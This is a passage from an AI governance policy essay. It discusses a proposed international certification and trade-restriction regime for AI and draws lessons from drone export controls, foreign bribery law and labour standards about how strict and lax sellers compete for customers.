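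Under the plan, certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export advanced chips and models to them. Suppose a Brazilian carmaker used a model from an uncertified country to design its brakes. It could not sell the car in any certified country, so switching to a careless AI supplier could cost it far more than it saved.

In one version, a country would have to write these trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Violators would then be punished automatically unless governments acted together to prevent it, whereas governments normally have to find the political will to punish violators.

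Trager and colleagues outline rules that would apply to some customers. Countries would license both companies that train large models and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The data centres would have to report customers who trained frontier models or used them for high-risk purposes, and could not serve unlicensed developers. Regulators would also control access to finished models. But the plan covers only civilian AI, so it would exclude armies and intelligence agencies.

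This approach follows the example of aviation, where the United States can ban a country's airlines if that country's safety oversight falls below international standards. AI would be harder to police, because a customs officer can identify an aircraft but cannot tell which model helped to write the software inside a car. Importers would need reliable records from every supplier, but a dishonest supplier could lie about which model it had used.

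Inspectors also need to know a lot about a model to judge whether it is safe, and rivals could exploit that knowledge. Trager and colleagues would protect trade secrets by leaving inspections to national regulators, but other countries would then have to trust a government that may want its own developers to win. The organisation could more easily check whether the regulator had suitable laws and staff than whether it had ignored a dangerous model.

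Trade law is a smaller obstacle. World Trade Organization rules allow restrictions that are necessary to protect life or health, provided they are not disguised protectionism. Judges decide what is necessary by considering how important the goal is, how much the restriction helps, how far it limits trade, and whether a milder measure would work. Trager and colleagues think their plan would probably pass if it reduced risk effectively and followed an agreed international standard. A ban on every product involving an uncertified model, including harmless products, would be harder to defend than a ban limited to dangerous systems.

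The most serious weakness is that powerful states may stay out. The threat of exclusion works only if the certified countries make up a large enough market, and Trager and colleagues concede that the stricter version of the plan could collapse if a few key markets left. Major powers' interests also diverge more in AI than in aviation or nuclear non-proliferation. In late 2026 the United States is threatening tariffs over foreign technology rules and China is building its own organisation, so neither looks likely to submit to an outside certifier.

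A smaller group of countries could agree on standards without waiting for the rest. Its members could share information more readily and reach agreement faster. They could also adopt the "no undercut" rule used by existing export-control groups, which stops a buyer refused by one member from turning to another. But nearly all the leading developers are in the United States and China. A group that included neither country would consist mostly of buyers, and it would have to be willing to give up the best models to enforce its rules.

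## What other export industries show

In other industries, strict and lax sellers have competed for the same foreign customers for decades. The United States limited its exports of armed drones while China sold them with fewer restrictions. The United States also banned foreign bribery 20 years before its main competitors agreed to do the same. Countries with very different labour protections compete for the same factories and orders. Governments made the rules in all three cases, so they are better evidence of what happens to binding rules than of how companies treat their own promises.

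### Armed drones

The United States and six other governments founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. It is voluntary and now has 35 members. They apply "a strong presumption to deny" exports of any missile or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, whatever the buyer wants it for. This presumption ruled out most sales of the American MQ-9 Reaper.

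China never joined the Missile Technology Control Regime. It agreed in 1992 to follow the regime's guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), and it claims that the drones it exports fall just below the limit. Other countries also design drones to stay under the limit. *Rising Demands and Proliferating Supply* (Sanders and Holderness, 2023) mentions an Israeli drone that carries 450 kilograms.

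The two countries also attached different conditions to their sales. Under a 2015 policy, buyers of American drones had to promise to obey international law and not to use the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. Washington could stop supplying spare parts and ammunition to a buyer that broke this promise. China imposed fewer restrictions, according to Al Majalla's *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, which quotes a retired Chinese general who considered this a major selling point.

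Several groups have counted the resulting sales. The aviation news outlet FlightGlobal used records from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks the arms trade, as did Sanders and Holderness. CNAS, a Washington think tank, compiled the *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024).

| Measure | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large drones exported, 2008–2018 | 194, all able to carry weapons | 22 | FlightGlobal |
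| Countries supplied with armed drones, 2011–2019 | 11 | 1 (France) | Al Majalla |
| Share of world drone exports by estimated production cost, 2011–2020 | 43% | 28% | Sanders and Holderness |
| Share of the 69 armed drone sales by China, Turkey and the United States, 2018–2023 | 26% | 8% | CNAS |

The American share is larger by cost than by number because American drones are more advanced and expensive. Turkey made the remaining 65% of sales in the last row, although it belongs to the MTCR. Its popular TB2 drone carries only about 150 kilograms, so the presumption of denial does not apply to it. An AI rule that covered only the most capable models would leave a similar gap if customers found smaller models good enough.

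### Whether China took American customers

China may have won buyers who would otherwise have bought American drones, or supplied countries that the United States would have refused. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, studied which countries sought and obtained armed drones between 1994 and 2019. Until 2010, whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference to either. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to do both, which Horowitz and colleagues attribute to China's entry into the market.

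Nine of China's 11 customers were non-democracies when they first acquired its drones. That supports the view that China mostly sold to buyers the United States would have refused. If China had won customers mainly by charging less, more democracies should have bought from it, although some may have avoided Chinese weapons for political reasons.

But Washington was willing to arm many of these governments in other ways. According to FlightGlobal, several of China's customers had long flown advanced American combat aircraft but could not get American drones. Jordan received armed Chinese drones. The Obama administration had opposed selling it Reapers, partly because of the MTCR, according to the Stimson Center, an American research organisation. Members of Congress later used the replacement argument to support the sale, saying it would keep allies from turning to China.

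So the United States often refused these buyers because the product was a drone, even though it trusted them with fighter jets. Few of them could turn to Israel, the largest drone exporter of the previous decade, because most Middle Eastern and African buyers had no diplomatic relations with it. In a 2018 report, described in Defense News' *Strict export regulations may be costing US industry billions in foreign sales* (2018), RAND concluded that American limits had left a gap in the market that competitors readily filled.

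The refusals still had some effect, because Chinese drones were cheaper but less capable. Saudi Arabia had already bought Chinese drones when it asked the United States for more than 100 MQ-9s in the spring of 2025, which suggests that the American refusal had delayed its access to a better weapon and that the United States had not lost the customer for good. Sanders and Holderness had expected many first-time buyers of Chinese drones to need few similar American ones, but Saudi Arabia is an important exception.

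### How the United States relaxed its drone rules

The United States relaxed its rules on exporting military drones in 2018, 2020 and 2025, and cited foreign competition each time. The 2018 policy let companies sell armed drones directly to foreign governments. The U.S. government listed trade first among the policy's five aims and wanted to avoid "ceding export opportunities to competitors".

In July 2020, President Trump lifted the presumption of denial for exports of drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour, which include the Reaper. The White House argued that the old standards gave countries outside the Missile Technology Control Regime an unfair advantage and hurt American industry. It had spent more than two years trying to persuade the other members to change the guidelines, and went ahead without their agreement. The Biden administration kept the change.

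The State Department went further in September 2025, when it began to review drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter jets. An American official told Reuters that the United States would become the leading supplier of drones and stop leaving the market to its Turkish and Chinese rivals (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). Israeli, Chinese and Turkish rivals often sell "under lighter or no restrictions" (Stone and Catchpole, 2025, *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports*).

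Another rule in August 2026 eased controls on many smaller drones, partly because buyers could already get similar products elsewhere. Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs* explains that the rule raised one flight-time threshold for stricter controls from 30 minutes to three hours.

These changes to US drone export policy mostly concerned who could buy a drone and how easily. The 2018 policy kept the rules against unlawful surveillance and force, and required buyers of armed drones to consult the United States periodically about how they used them. American law still restricts what buyers may do with American weapons. An AI developer under pressure could likewise accept more customers while keeping its usage policy.

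At least one large buyer objected to the remaining conditions. The United Arab Emirates suspended talks on a $23 billion arms package in 2021, and its officials complained that American limits on where and how they could use F-35 fighter jets violated their sovereignty. The Pentagon called its requirements "universal, non-negotiable", according to PBS's *U.A.E. will suspend discussions on $23B weapons deal with U.S*. The United States could be firm because few aircraft compare with the F-35. It would have had less bargaining power over a drone that the UAE could replace with a Chinese one.

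The United States did not quickly win back the market by loosening its rules. CNAS found that it still rarely exported armed drones after the 2020 change. Sales have since improved, and Shephard's *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI* puts signed deals for the newest version of the Reaper at $12 billion. But Gulf states have become more interested in Chinese drones since the war with Iran began. Al-Monitor's *How Iran war is giving China an opening in Gulf drone market* (2026) attributes the drones' appeal to lower prices, faster delivery and fewer restrictions on use. A seller that drops a condition may therefore gain little if its customers left mainly for a better price.

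Export pressure was only one reason for the changes. The White House wanted allies to have better weapons, and American manufacturers stood to gain from looser rules. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that an exception for drones could later help justify one for missiles.

### Foreign bribery when one country bans it alone

In 1977, after a series of scandals, the United States passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA). It was the first law in any country to make bribery abroad a crime, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Bribery Beyond Borders* (2025). *Policeman for the World*, by Christensen, Maffett and Rauter, explains that the act bans bribes to foreign officials and requires companies to maintain internal controls.

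For the next two decades, American companies competed with rivals that could legally pay bribes abroad. In Germany and France, those bribes were even tax-deductible. American exporters were in the same position as the careful company in the two-seller example, and major business groups lobbied through most of the 1980s to repeal the ban.

Studies disagree about how much business American companies lost because of the 1977 ban on foreign bribery. Graham (1984), in *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act: A New Perspective*, compared American trade with countries where bribery was and was not a serious problem, and found no harm to American companies' competitive position. Beck, Maher and Tschoegl (1991), in *The Impact of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act on US Exports*, found at most a small effect on exports. By contrast, Hines (1995), in *Forbidden Payment*, used four measures of American business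 activity, including investment and aircraft sales, and found that activity in bribe-prone countries fell sharply after 1977. He concluded that the ban had weakened American companies without significantly reducing the importance of bribery.

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Most exports go to private buyers, and an exporter of machine parts may never need an official's approval. But a state-owned airline may place a single order worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a minister may decide which company gets it. Total exports can therefore stay steady while companies lose the contracts where bribes matter most. Similarly, an AI developer that bans the use of its models for surveillance might lose few ordinary customers but still lose contracts with interior ministries.

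Part of the fall in American business that Hines found after 1977 might also reflect other events, such as the debt crises that hit many developing countries in the early 1980s. And the government seldom enforced the law. According to *The Political Economy of the FCPA* (2017), it brought only 52 cases by the end of 2000, or about two a year, which dampened worries about competitiveness for many years. If many companies went on paying bribes, the small effect on exports is little guide to the cost of obeying the ban.

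### Bringing competitors into the bribery ban

American companies eventually supported making their rivals follow the same rule instead. In 1997, members of the OECD and several other countries signed a convention requiring each to make foreign bribery a crime. Congress amended the American law in 1998 so that prosecutors could also charge foreign companies whose bribery had a connection, often a modest one, to the United States.

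In *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, Jensen and Malesky (2018) tested whether the convention changed what companies do. They surveyed foreign investors in Vietnam, using a method that hides individual answers because few managers will admit to bribery. Companies are randomly split into two groups. Each company in the first group sees a list of harmless activities and reports how many it has done, without saying which. The second group sees the same list with bribery added. If the first group's average were 1.5 and the second's 1.7 (invented figures), that would mean about 20% of companies had paid bribes.

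The effect of the OECD's anti-bribery convention depended on enforcement. After the OECD began a tougher round of reviews in 2010, companies from countries in the convention reduced their bribery compared with companies from other countries. Those countries had signed more than a decade earlier, so signing alone was apparently not enough.

The study covers only one host country. The gap it measures could also widen without a fall in total bribery, if companies from outside the convention responded by paying more bribes to win the business that others had given up. China has not joined, so the convention doesn't bind all of the main competitors in a country like Vietnam.

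American enforcement also became much stricter after 2000, and companies paid a record $1.8 billion in penalties and related payments in 2010. Parts of the business community pushed back in response (Rose-Ackerman and Hunt 2012).

In February 2025, President Trump paused enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA). He argued in the order that excessive enforcement harmed American competitiveness, and the White House complained that the law barred American companies from practices common among their international competitors. In June the Justice Department let cases resume under new guidelines, but told prosecutors to consider whether the bribery had deprived American companies of a fair chance to compete.

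The complaint was much weaker in 2025 than in 1980, because Germany, France, Japan and Britain had since banned foreign bribery too, but it still had some force where the competitors were Chinese. The convention also forbids governments to let national economic interests influence their enforcement, so the American pause is hard to reconcile with it. Britain, France and Switzerland responded in March 2025 by setting up a joint anti-corruption taskforce. The common rule had reduced the pressure to give way but had not ended it after a quarter of a century.

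### Labour standards

Countries that compete for factories may be tempted to weaken workers' rights, such as the right to form a union. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013) looked for this effect in *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?*, using data on 135 countries from 1985 to 2002. Their main measure scored each country's labour rights using reports of 37 kinds of violation. They tested whether a country's score depended on a weighted average of other countries' scores.

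When labour standards fell in other countries, a country's own standards tended to fall too. The link was stronger for labour practices than for labour laws, which suggests that governments responded to competition mainly by enforcing their laws less. For example, a country that wants to attract a clothing manufacturer can keep its union law unchanged but send fewer inspectors.

This kind of evidence cannot fully separate competition from other causes. A worldwide recession could lead many governments to neglect workers' rights at the same time, and a rise in reported violations may be partly due to better reporting. The study measures competition for investment, whereas AI developers compete for customers.

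Customers can push standards upwards instead. *Trade-Based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash, 2009) covers 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002. Those that exported mainly to countries with strong labour laws tended to have stronger laws themselves. This is often called a "California effect", after California's strict car emission rules, which spread to other places. The effect was weaker for labour practices than for laws.

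The two studies are compatible, because a country's customers may lead it to improve its laws while its competitors lead it to neglect enforcement. An AI developer that sells to both European banks and authoritarian governments faces similar pressures. It could publish a strict usage policy to satisfy the banks and rarely check whether the governments follow it. Anyone who looked only at the policy would conclude that standards were rising.

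A European shopper who cares about garment workers wants the factory to treat them better, but a ministry that buys AI to monitor journalists is itself the danger.

### How well the comparisons fit AI

Whether these cases apply to AI depends largely on whether the seller hosts the model or lets customers download it.

| | Armed drones | Foreign bribery | Labour standards | Hosted AI models | Open-weight models |
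|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | A few countries make most sales | Thousands of companies | More than 100 countries | A few leading developers | Several, many of them Chinese |
| Ease of switching | Slow, because crews need training and parts | Easy until the contract is signed | Easy for orders, slow for factories | Easy for software firms, harder for governments | Easy |
| Monitoring after sale | Partial, through reports and inspections | Less important, because the rule covers the seller's conduct | Depends on local inspectors | Good, unless privacy terms prevent it | Almost none |
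| Can outsiders verify compliance? | Sales often, use rarely | With difficulty, from company accounts | Laws easily, practices with difficulty | Only with access to the seller's records | They can test the model but not see its use |
| Did the main outside supplier join? | No, though China promised to follow the guidelines | Western rivals did; China did not | Most countries accept common standards, but penalties are weak | No Chinese developer has joined the American agreements | No |

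Bribery is the best comparison for hosted models because in both cases the seller keeps records that an auditor or prosecutor could examine, and a rule can cover most of the leading competitors without covering every company. Jensen and Malesky's results suggest that such a rule for AI would need regular outside checks. The comparison is weaker for sales to governments, because bribery is illegal almost everywhere, while a government can legalize its own surveillance.

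Drones are closer to open-weight models. A cheaper product with fewer conditions was good enough for many buyers, and its main supplier stayed outside the agreement. By refusing to sell, the United States could delay those buyers' access to the best drones but could not stop them from getting armed drones. Open weights are even harder to control, because drone buyers eventually need spare parts and ammunition, while people who have downloaded a model need nothing more from its developer.
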